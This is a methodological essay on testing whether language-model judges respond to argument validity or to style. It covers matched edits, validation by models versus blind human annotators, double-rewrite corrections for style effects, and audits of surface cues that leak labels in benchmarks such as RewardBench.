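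The bridge argument contains everything the judge needs to assess it. A judge that can follow the logic has no reason to defer to anyone, so supporting text should have less influence. The size of the shift in JUPE is therefore a poor guide to how large the shift would be with arguments. The judges also ran at the lowest available reasoning setting, which probably matters more for following logic than for reading a chart.

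A crossed design with four versions compares ornate reasons with plain ones, but both may persuade simply because they are reasons. Borrowing the baseline, a version that states only the conclusion ("This bridge is safe"), would show how much the judge's acceptance rises when it reads any argument, even an invalid one. The difference between the ornate and plain versions would then show how much of that rise is due to style.

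## Checking that a rewrite changed only what it should

A crossed design gives the right answer only if each edit did what the experimenter intended, so every pair needs two checks. A manipulation check tests whether the edit changed the intended property and nothing else. A direction check tests whether the correct verdict changed, which it should after a validity edit but not after a style rewrite.

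An edit can pass the manipulation check and still fail the direction check. Suppose an experimenter tries to introduce a flaw into "This bridge passed, so it is probably safe" by deleting "probably" and changing nothing else. If the argument also says that every bridge that passes is safe, the stronger conclusion follows too, and a judge is right to accept both versions.

Mistakes in checking the rewrites bias the results. If a style rewrite alters a claim and nobody notices, the judge's response to the new claim is counted as part of the style effect. If an edit meant to make an argument invalid leaves it valid, a judge that correctly keeps its verdict looks insensitive to logic.

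### Checking the text and its readers

Manipulation checks should examine the text itself. Persuasion researchers often ask readers whether they noticed the difference instead, but O'Keefe (2003) argues in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* that this is a mistake. If an experiment compares a long message with a short one, the word counts establish the difference even if readers don't notice it. Readers' impressions are better used to explain why an edit had an effect.

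O'Keefe also criticizes the common practice of defining a strong argument as one that made earlier readers think mostly favorable thoughts. That definition would ruin a matched pair, since those readers may have favored the "good" version partly for its style.

Researchers can check length or metaphors by counting, but there is no agreed list of features that make a text warm or emotional. They still need readers' ratings for these properties, especially when an edit has no effect on the verdict. The German factual arguments whose emotion score barely changed are an example.

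The experimenter should also decide in advance how much off-target change to allow. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), which measures how people phrase requests for advice to language models, used 180 minimal pairs and fixed three criteria before any edited prompt existed. The target score had to move in the predicted direction, no other score could move more than the target, and the other scores had to stay within a stated limit. For an ornate rewrite, this could mean that imagery increases, formality increases less than imagery, and length changes by no more than 10%. Without the limit, formality could rise almost as much as imagery. In one case, the target score fell even though the edit changed the prompts as intended, which is evidence that the researchers had misnamed the score.

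*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) shows why a quick reading isn't enough. The researchers reviewed 10 of their rewritten news articles and found that 9 kept the key facts well enough. But the average length had fallen from 231 words to 139, and the rewrites scored only 0.52 out of 1 for keeping the names in the originals. The paper therefore treats the experiment as a diagnostic, not a clean test of style.

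A rewrite can unintentionally change what readers believe about things the text doesn't mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling a country "a democracy" also changes what people believe about its location. Similarly, "this noble span" may make a judge picture an old stone bridge and worry about its condition. Comparing lists of premises won't reveal this, but asking a separate group of readers to guess the bridge's age might.

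### Why a model's word is circular

A program can count words and names, but deciding whether the correct verdict has changed means judging an argument. If a language model makes that decision, the experimenter is using one model judge to grade another.

Suppose that 100 validity edits all break their arguments, and the judge under test would detect 30 of them. A second model screens the edits beforehand and keeps only the 40 that it detects as broken. If the two models' misses are unrelated, the judge will detect about 12 of those 40, and its score will stay at about 30%. If the models mostly miss the same edits, the judge might detect 28 of the 40 and score 70%, because the screening would have removed most of the edits that the judge misses.

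In an early version of their procedure for preparing the edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if a model judged that it made the claim go further. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more forceful. Each of its responses identified the change but dismissed it as unimportant.

Using a screening model from another company only partly solves the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

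Newer judges show the same tendency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that on all seven of its test sets with graded criteria, model judges agreed more with each other than with human labels. The paper also examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Three language models from different companies repeated those errors in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

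*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested which model should confirm that an edit has changed the correct label. Five models edited texts to change their labels, 15 models judged whether the edits had succeeded, and 90 people judged a sample. Judges from a different model family than the editor, with no special training on the task, most often came close to the human results. But even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 22.8 percentage points in the share of edits they considered successful. The data set closest to validity, out of three, covers whether one sentence follows from another. People found that every sampled edit in that set had changed the label, but the models' figures were 14 to 62 points lower.

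For formal arguments, a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of premises, can settle the question. *LogicSkills* (2026) pairs each valid argument with five invalid ones that have the same premises but different conclusions, and a solver certifies them all. The sentences come from a fixed vocabulary, so the English is unlikely to differ in meaning from the logic. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) also checks its edits with solvers, but then has a language model translate the edited formulas back into English. The solver certifies only the formulas, so someone has to check the meaning again after translation. A translation that turns "only if" into "if", for example, reverses the conditional.

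### Changes in meaning that models approve

Models that screen style rewrites tend to approve too many. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent water" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Gemma 4 31B then reworded the rest of each passage but copied the changed sentence exactly. Four models judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the source, and the correct answer was always no. The table shows how often they answered yes.

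| Screening model | Planted change only | Rest reworded too | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Style rewrites often reword nearly everything, so the relevant columns are the two on the right. Without the checklist, even the strictest model approved almost a quarter of the altered passages. In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. When the rest was reworded too, DeepSeek mentioned the change, called it minor, and approved the passage. The reworded passages should have been easier to reject, because a review of 24 of them found another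 possible change in meaning in 20.

The checklist required the models to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency word and causal claim. It worked very well on these passages, but the experiment can't show how many faithful rewrites it would reject. The only acceptable version the models saw differed from the source only in a heading, so a model that rejected every reworded passage would have scored perfectly. Anyone who adopts the checklist should first test it on rewrites that people have confirmed as faithful.

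People don't always agree about meaning either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked 282 scientific claims that models had rewritten and judged 81.8% of them consistent with the originals. Their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human labels are useful only if the question is precise and the experimenter measures how often people give the same answer.

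### Blind human labels

Chen and colleagues designed their main experiment to meet both conditions. It concerns scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Some edits widen a claim, for example from "this basin" to "all basins". Others strengthen a claim without widening it, for example from "may improve performance" to "substantially and consistently improves performance". A third group changes only surface features, such as formatting or clause order.

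A model from one family wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that each edit made only the requested change and kept the facts and register the same. The researchers also limited the change in length to 10%. These checks did not determine whether the edited claim was overstated.

Three paid annotators made that decision. They saw both sentences in random order, along with the evidence, and did not know which sentence was the original or what kind of edit had been made. They said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words that went too far. Surface edits were mixed in with the other edits, so annotators could not assume that something was wrong. Models from a third family were then the judges.

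Before collecting any labels, the researchers decided to drop any type of edit on which annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. They measured agreement as the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer, averaged over the three possible pairs. Dropping these types is sensible because if competent readers can't agree on whether an edit changes the claim, there is no right answer to score a judge against.

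They used plain agreement because measures that correct for chance can mislead when one answer is very common. For changes of register, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, nearly always answering that the claim was the same. The chance-corrected figure was only 0.32, because people who always gave the common answer would agree almost as often.

The annotators labeled 478 pairs and agreed with each other 85.2% of the time. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to make a claim go too far. Of the 42 failures, 19 came from one type of edit, which restates a single observation as a general fact. Annotators usually agreed about these edits, but they often agreed that the claim had not changed in the intended way. Without the direction check, a judge that correctly kept its verdict on these pairs would have lost points for it.

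### Padding that made a claim

The surface edits did worse, and only 96 of 190 survived. Changes to formatting, register and word order were almost always harmless, but both types of edit that made sentences longer failed.

Part of the problem was that the rewriting model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert that a finding is established. In a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators thought that the claim had changed in 31. The researchers revised the instructions three times without success. They then had a program reject any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list, and the number fell to 5 of 46. The filter will miss phrases that aren't on the list, but the model can't ignore it as it can an instruction.

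Even after filtering, the annotators disagreed about whether adding explanatory detail changed a claim, such as when "aerosols" became "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought that 32 of the 46 filtered sentences changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The annotators' instructions had not covered this case. The dissenting annotator's view is reasonable, at least for this example, since many aerosols are natural and the longer version seems to exclude them.

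Agreement was only 0.404 for explanatory detail and 0.689 for padding, so the researchers dropped both. None of the remaining surface edits therefore tests the effect of length, one of the best-known influences on judges' verdicts. However, all seven judges tended to rate longer sentences slightly higher, with correlations between 0.025 and 0.114.

### Invariance and sensitivity

The experiment measures invariance (S) on surface edits and sensitivity (R) on edits that should change the verdict. Each judge graded how well a claim matched its evidence, and the researchers used a cutoff to convert the grades to verdicts. The averages given earlier, 0.945 for S and 0.319 for R, come from cutoffs where S was at least 0.90. The table breaks the results down by type of edit.

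| Edit | Effect on claim | Confirmed by annotators | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Widened | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring field | Widened | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| One observation stated as a general fact | Widened | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
| Larger population | Widened | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strengthened | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
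| Intensifier added | Strengthened | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strengthened | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | None | 22 of 23 | 8.4% |
| More formal register | None | 54 of 55 | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | None | 20 of 20 | 2.9% |

R can't be interpreted without S. An R of 0.319 shows some sensitivity only because the judges changed 5.5% of their verdicts after surface edits. If they had changed 32% after surface edits too, R would show only how often their verdicts fluctuate.

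Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, but when it graded the same sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Its S of 0.917 mostly rules out noise as the explanation for its sensitivity, because random fluctuations would have changed its verdicts after surface edits too. Llama 4 Scout had an R of only 0.093, but a test of invariance alone would have made it look like one of the best judges, because its S of 0.979 tied for the highest.

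These scores probably understate what the judges detected, since a judge can lower its grade without crossing the cutoff. Most of the seven judges are also small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better.

The judges caught widened claims more often than strengthened ones, with an average R of 0.383 against 0.262. All seven judges showed this difference, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. But the two groups overlap, since judges noticed a missing condition, which strengthens a claim, more often than a larger population, which widens it. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping, devised after they saw the results, fits the data at least as well.

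Differences between individual edits matter more for experiments on arguments. With the same judges, a researcher who breaks arguments by changing quantifiers may find a validity effect twice as large as one who breaks them by deleting hedges.

Deleting "probably" from a conclusion can make an argument both overclaimed and invalid, but an argument can also be invalid without overclaiming. If the rule in the bridge argument is reversed, the conclusion no longer follows, even though no statement has become more forceful. This experiment doesn't show how often judges would notice that kind of error.

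The researchers also did not run some planned analyses. In the abstract and conclusion, they state that telling a model to be accurate affects widening and strengthening in opposite ways, but in the results section they say they did not measure this, so it remains a prediction. They also did not test whether polling a judge repeatedly, or combining several judges, raises R.

### When models validate minimal pairs

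Tang and Qu measured what happens to a benchmark when models, rather than people, validate it. They studied grammar, using sentence pairs that many people had already judged. Besides the 348 English pairs from BLiMP, they used 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) checked the labels, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately. The table gives the results for English, where a bad label is one that at most half of the people supported.

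| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Bad labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Models rating sentences separately | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

The models that chose between sentences were much worse than one person at finding bad labels, which is a validator's job. They agreed with people more often than a panel of five did, but only 19 of the 348 labels were bad, so a validator that approved every label would also agree with people about 95% of the time. The models that rated sentences separately caught about as many bad labels as one person but also rejected many good pairs.

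The good pairs that the validating models rejected were also harder for the models being tested. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models with up to 9 billion parameters on the English and French pairs that most people supported. The models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the main validator, Gemini's ratings, had rejected than on those it had accepted. The gap was in the same direction for all 70 combinations of tested model and validation method. In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred the sentence with "copinages" to the one with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven validation methods flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the "copinages" sentence.

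Deleting every pair rejected based on Gemini's ratings raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. The filter made the benchmark easier by removing items that models get wrong and people get right.

Some of the rejected pairs are hard for everyone. Pairs that one person rejected but most other people supported were also 13.7 points harder for the tested models. The gap was larger for all seven model-based methods, which suggests that the validators and the tested models make some of the same errors. When Tang and Qu repeated the study in Dutch with the same procedure, the gap was 13.4 points and accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the difference between this gap and the one for a single person's rejections was less clear.

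The filter barely changed which of the tested models ranked highest. If this result for grammar also holds for arguments, a researcher who only wants to rank judges may lose little by using model validators. The risk is greater when the size of the validity effect matters, because the filter could make that effect look larger than it is.

Tang and Qu recommend having people review the pairs that a model flags instead of deleting those pairs. For matched arguments, people should also check a random sample of the pairs that the model accepted, since Kaliutau's results suggest that the model will miss many altered claims.

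## How quality leaks through style and how to correct for it

Even in carefully written pairs, style and quality can remain mixed in three ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A style rewrite improves the argument | The ornate version of "This bridge passed, so it is safe" also states that every bridge that passes is safe | Compare two rewrites with each other, not with the original |
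| A validity edit leaves a trace in the style | The invalid versions are always a few words longer | Test whether a simple program can spot them, then rebalance the set |
| The style is part of the quality | The plain version is easier to follow | Decide whether clarity should count |

Accidental improvements and stylistic traces are errors, so an experimenter can try to remove them. But whether a judge should reward clarity depends on what the judge is supposed to measure.

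### What models change when they rewrite arguments

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked six language models to improve arguments and compared the texts before and after on 57 measures. The arguments came from student essays, three successive drafts of essays about self-driving cars, and a collection of very short texts in English and German. The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1, the largest model.

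On average, the models shortened the longer texts by 5% to 37% but lengthened the very short ones by about 40%. The short texts most resemble the arguments in many matched-pair experiments. In Llama's versions of them, a classifier labeled about one more sentence per text as a claim. Where an original cited references, Llama sometimes invented more.

In the longer texts, the number of premises fell by between 2.5 and 8.9 per text. Some of the missing premises may still be there, because the classifier counted sentences and Llama often merged several into one.

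Models usually rated the rewrites as more persuasive and coherent than the originals. Two blinded human reviewers preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. But the reasoning didn't necessarily improve. One essay claimed, with little explanation, that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and Llama kept the claim without explaining it.

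These models were instructed to improve the arguments, unlike models asked for a style rewrite. But models also make large changes when instructed not to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 of the essays about self-driving cars. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns.

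One edit meant to correct only grammar damaged the argument. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In the edited version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but the conclusion is still that America is not ready. The premise now supports the opposite conclusion, and the "perhaps" is gone. The models usually also received an expert's feedback on the draft, which may have encouraged some of the larger changes.

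### Rewriting twice

If a rewriting model also tidies every text it rewrites, comparing a rewrite with its original measures the effect of the tidying as well as the style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose comparing two rewrites instead in *RATE*, so that the model has tidied both. They developed the method for reward models, but it works for any judge that gives scores.

For an argument that starts out ornate, the procedure is:

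1. Have a model rewrite the argument in a plain style and change nothing else.
2. Have the same model rewrite that plain version in an ornate style.
3. Have the judge score both rewrites, and subtract the plain score from the ornate one.

An argument that starts out plain goes the other way, to ornate and back to plain. The original's score isn't used in either case. If y is the original, Re(y, style) is a rewrite in the given style, and R is the judge's score, the style effect for one argument is

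Ornate original: R(Re(Re(y, plain), ornate)) − R(Re(y, plain))

Plain original: R(Re(y, ornate)) − R(Re(Re(y, ornate), plain))

The estimate is the average over all the arguments.

Reber and colleagues illustrate this with a film review to which they had added typos. They used GPT-4o to change whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and it corrected the typos without being asked.

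| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, so opening vowels had no effect on the reward model's score. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but that difference came from the typos.

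#### The two assumptions

Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends on the style and the fixed content, and a part E that depends on things the rewriting model may change by accident. A comparison of the original with the first rewrite then gives

style effect + (E of original − E of first rewrite)

and a comparison of the two rewrites gives

style effect + (E of second rewrite − E of first rewrite).

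In the film review, the first bracket is −2.0 and the second is 0.

The method assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, in which case the second bracket averages zero. The model must be equally likely to make a given change when writing ornate text and when writing plain text, but its changes can vary from one rewrite to the next. The method also assumes additivity, meaning that an accidental change has the same effect on the score whatever the style and the fixed content. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) under these assumptions.

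The method needs rewriting models to make different texts more alike, and there is some evidence that they do. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models from three providers moved personal stories toward a common register. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third but did not alter their direction. Telling a model to "change nothing else" will therefore probably not remove the need for a correction.

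#### The tests

Reber and colleagues tested the method in semi-synthetic experiments, which add a known pattern to real texts. In one, they added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words increased, a simple comparison of the two groups of reviews made the reward model appear increasingly biased against initial vowels. Comparing originals with single rewrites had the same problem, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

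The next experiment measured how length affects a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Length should have little effect, but the researchers selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The simple comparison then gave a badly wrong estimate. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the link between length and positivity grew stronger.

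A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, but nobody knew the true effect. A method that always overestimated it by the same amount would also have given a constant estimate.

These experiments test well whether patterns in the original texts contaminate the estimate. They test the assumption about direction less well, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting. None of them included a deliberate error that occurs in only one direction.

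### Does the method suit arguments?

The method can handle a reason that a model adds by accident, provided that the reason survives the second rewrite. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original text asks what the user means by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o made the text more positive, it answered the question instead, and the answer remained when it made the text negative again. The original scored 0.077, the first rewrite 0.108 and the second 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.031 for positive tone, but much of that probably comes from the answer. Comparing the two rewrites, which both contain the answer, gives 0.014.

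However, ornate and plain rewriting may cause different errors, because a model is prone to add reasons and images when making an argument grander and to cut them when making it plainer. Suppose the ornate rewrites always contain an extra reason that raises a judge's score by 6 points, and the plain rewrites never do. The double-rewrite estimate will then be 6 points too high. Starting with a mixture of ornate and plain originals won't help, because both formulas subtract a plain rewrite from an ornate one.

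*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to study five features of answers, but in some of its examples, changing the style also changes the content. One specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and lowers the risk of diabetes, while its vague counterpart says that exercise "supports health". A model can make the specific answer vague by deleting facts, but it has to find or invent facts to make the vague answer specific.

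A different kind of error, caused by the number of times a model has rewritten a text, does cancel out. A text rewritten twice may differ from one rewritten once, even if the style is the same. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models paraphrase a text repeatedly, the paraphrases alternate between two narrow groups of wordings. Suppose the true style effect is 5 points and a second rewrite always lowers a text's score by 2 points. Ornate originals will give an estimate of 3, because their ornate version is the second rewrite, and plain originals will give 7, because their plain version is. With equal numbers of each, the average is 5, the true effect.

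Bharadwaj and colleagues did not have this protection because they always started from the ordinary answer. They rewrote it once to produce the version with the feature and again to produce the version without it, so any loss of quality from the second rewrite looks like a preference for the feature.

The additivity assumption is also doubtful for arguments. Correcting the grammar may make it easier for a judge to see that one argument is good and another is bad, so it could raise one score and lower the other. Acceptance rates can also violate additivity because they are capped at 100%. If additivity is the only assumption that fails, the comparison still measures a real style effect, but it measures that effect in texts the rewriting model has tidied, which may differ from the effect in the originals.

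The second rewrite can also make the style stronger than it was in the original. One original in the *RATE* data, labeled negative, calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o changed this to "a wonderful example" and then to "a disappointing example". Similarly, an argument with one modest metaphor might return with five. The estimate then reflects the rewriting model's version of ornate style, so the experimenter should check how ornate the second rewrites are. Some texts have no clear style to reverse. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative again, the new question was whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

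The most useful safeguard is to list the premises and conclusion of both rewrites and discard or repair the pair if the lists differ. Comparing each rewrite with the original isn't enough, because the judge's two scores come from the rewrites. Small errors will remain, and they matter more when the intended change is small. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate groups of model judges, shows mathematically that its correction tolerates imperfect rewrites as long as their errors are small relative to the effect of the intended change. A barely noticeable style edit is therefore risky even if it introduces only a minor error. Very heavy restyling is also risky, because it altered the substance of research ideas more often in Ji and colleagues' experiment.

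#### Why it does not work for validity edits

Repairing a broken argument may not restore the original. In the invalid version of the bridge argument, every safe bridge passes the load test, this bridge passed, and so it is safe. A model could repair this version by reversing the rule, by adding that only safe bridges pass, or by concluding only that the bridge may be safe. These repairs produce three different arguments, and only the first is the original.

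Repairs also tend to add material. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a general method from informal logic, which adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This makes any argument valid, but it also lengthens the argument and adds a premise that readers may find hard to believe. If a model breaks a good argument and then repairs it this way, comparing the two rewrites also measures the effect of that premise.

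The error therefore depends on the direction almost by definition. For validity, it is better to write both versions by swapping phrases or changing one sentence, as in the earlier examples, and then check whether the edit left traces in the style.

### When style is part of quality

Double rewriting cannot remove the effect of clarity. If an argument is clearer in plain wording than in ornate wording, every rewrite that changes the style also changes the clarity, so the estimated effect of style includes the effect of clarity.

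A judge's preference for the clearer version of an argument is a bias only if clarity shouldn't count. A judge deciding whether a conclusion follows should give the same answer for a clear version and a clumsy one, as long as it can understand both. But a judge picking the better explanation for a student has good reason to prefer the clear one. The experimenter should therefore decide whether clarity counts before collecting verdicts, and state the criterion in the judge's instructions.

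One option is to compare the judge's preferences with people's. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of rewrites. Four reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but most people liked the lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Three language models used as judges preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, whereas people did so about half the time.

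This separates the tastes a judge shares with people from those it doesn't. It doesn't show which tastes are justified, since people can also mistake good wording for good reasoning. Subtracting the human preference from the judge's would hide any bias they share, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn whether eloquence misleads judges.

An experimenter who wants to study style apart from clarity can choose rewrites that are equally easy to understand. A separate group of readers could restate each version's premises and conclusion, and the experimenter could keep only the pairs whose two versions they restate equally well. The style effect then excludes any advantage a style gains by being clearer. The remaining effect may be small for a style such as plainness, whose main attraction is clarity.

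### Guessing the answer from the surface

A surface-only audit tests whether edits to an argument's validity also changed its style. The experimenter trains a simple classifier on only surface features, such as length and punctuation, and checks how often it picks the version labeled as better. If these features don't help predict the label, the classifier should be right about half the time.

Chen and colleagues used three such predictors. One uses only the number of words. Another uses ten numbers, including counts of punctuation marks and the rates of digits, capital letters and hedges. The third uses fragments of three to five characters, which can also capture some vocabulary. None of them is given the evidence a claim is based on. The researchers kept texts from the same source together when dividing the data for training and testing, because a predictor could otherwise learn the answer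 for a source in training and reuse it in testing. They also retrained each predictor on shuffled labels to check that the procedure itself did not leak the answers.

They applied the audit to public collections used to test judges and reward models. In the paired version, the predictor takes two answers to the same question and predicts which one has the better label.

| Collection | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Correct guesses |
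|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | People's votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |

A judge that scores 67% on MT-Bench has done no better than a program that can't follow an argument. The judge may still be reasoning well, but its score isn't evidence that it is.

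Labels that depend on how a text was produced can leak far more. Chen and colleagues ran the same audit on a collection of scientific claims, built by an overlapping group of researchers, that labels each text by its role in its pair. The predictor was right 99.6% of the time, and the preferred texts all fell within a narrow range of lengths. Having a model write all the invalid arguments but not the valid ones risks the same result. A length instruction offers limited protection. When Kaliutau asked Gemma 4 31B to stay within 15% of the original length, 16 of 80 rewrites missed the target.

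#### A length control that reversed the bias

RewardBench controls for length to stop a reward model from succeeding just by preferring longer answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the better answer is now the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer is therefore correct 59.7% of the time, which accounts for most of the predictor's success. This imbalance unfairly raises the scores of reward models that favor short answers and lowers the scores of those that favor long ones.

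The control should have made the better answer longer in about half of the pairs, so that length did not predict quality. For matched arguments, the experimenter can aim for this balance directly by making as many validity edits that lengthen the text as edits that shorten it.

RM-Bench, which presents both right and wrong answers in each of three styles, did best in the paired audit. Its score of 54.7% is still above chance, so its right and wrong answers differ slightly in surface features.

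#### Single texts and pairs

A test on single texts can miss a leak that is obvious in pairs. Suppose every valid argument is 5 words shorter than its invalid counterpart, but lengths vary between topics with a standard deviation of 50 words. A predictor given one argument at a time will be right only about 52% of the time, even with the best length cutoff, because 120 words may be short for one topic and long for another. A predictor given both versions can choose the shorter one and always be right.

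Close matching makes this kind of leak easier to exploit because the two versions differ in little else. The audit should therefore use pairs if judges will choose between two versions, but the single-text audit is closer to their task if they will see one argument at a time.

Chen and colleagues present their results as an example of leaks that single-text tests miss, but the figures don't clearly support this. They report paired results as percentages and single-text results as chance-corrected agreement, where 0 means guessing. This makes the leak in RewardBench look much weaker in the single-text score of 0.303 than in the paired result of 62.4%. But half of the texts carry the better label, so 0.303 corresponds to about 65% correct. For RM-Bench, the single-text score of 0.221 corresponds to about 61%.

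A predictor given both texts should do at least as well as one given a single text, since it could use only one of them. The paired results in the table are therefore probably underestimates for these two collections, and the true figure for RM-Bench may be further from chance than 54.7%.

#### After finding a leak

A successful predictor doesn't always mean that the labels are faulty. On MT-Bench, people may have voted for longer answers because those answers were longer or because they contained more useful information. The audit can't distinguish these explanations, and the same problem arises with clarity. Validity edits are a simpler case, because length has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows.

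Reversing the cues can test whether a judge relies on them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined 790 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a collection for testing truthfulness. A predictor using only surface features scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had a model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers were longer, hedged their claims and opened with a negation, as true answers in the original collection tended to, while the true answers were bare positive statements. A judge that follows the old cues should do worse than chance on these pairs.

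A reversed set is useful for diagnosis, but a judge with the opposite style preferences will do well on it even if it ignores validity. A set for measuring the validity effect should have the cue on the valid side in half of the pairs and on the invalid side in the other half.

An audit result near 50% also needs enough pairs to be reliable. With 100 pairs, chance can move the result by 10 percentage points, and with 400 it can move it by 5. The predictor can also find only the cues that its features capture. For example, word counts and punctuation won't reveal that the invalid versions sound slightly awkward, but a judge may notice. An easy additional check is to show people the two versions with the key terms replaced by nonsense words and ask which one reads more naturally.

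## Whether the rewrites resemble real arguments

The more tightly an experimenter controls a pair, the less it resembles the arguments that judges usually see. Reversing one sentence of the bridge argument breaks the logic and changes little else, so the cause of a different verdict is fairly clear. But that argument is only 17 words long, while real arguments can run for pages, leave premises unstated and contain a weak step that is hard to spot among good ones. Comparing two real essays would be more realistic but would bring back confounding.

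### Natural, typical and hard to spot

An edited argument can be realistic in three senses, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. The text can read naturally, its flaw can resemble the mistakes people make, and the flaw can be as hard to spot as real ones.

An experiment with programming exercises shows that text can look natural and still contain atypical flaws. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write programs with one logical error each. Two raters split 196 of these and 205 faulty student programs between them, without knowing which were which. They attributed 83.7% of the model's programs to students and rated its errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The paper doesn't report how often they correctly identified the students' programs,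 so they may have tended to answer "student" whatever the source.

The model and the students made different kinds of errors. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong "if" test, made up 46% of the model's errors and 25% of the students'. Another 28% of the students' errors fitted no single category, in some cases because the whole approach was wrong or several slips occurred together, compared with 7% of the model's. The model was told to make exactly one error, which explains part of the difference, but experimenters give similar instructions when they ask for a broken argument. Textbook fallacies are also easy to classify, because teachers choose them to be recognizable.

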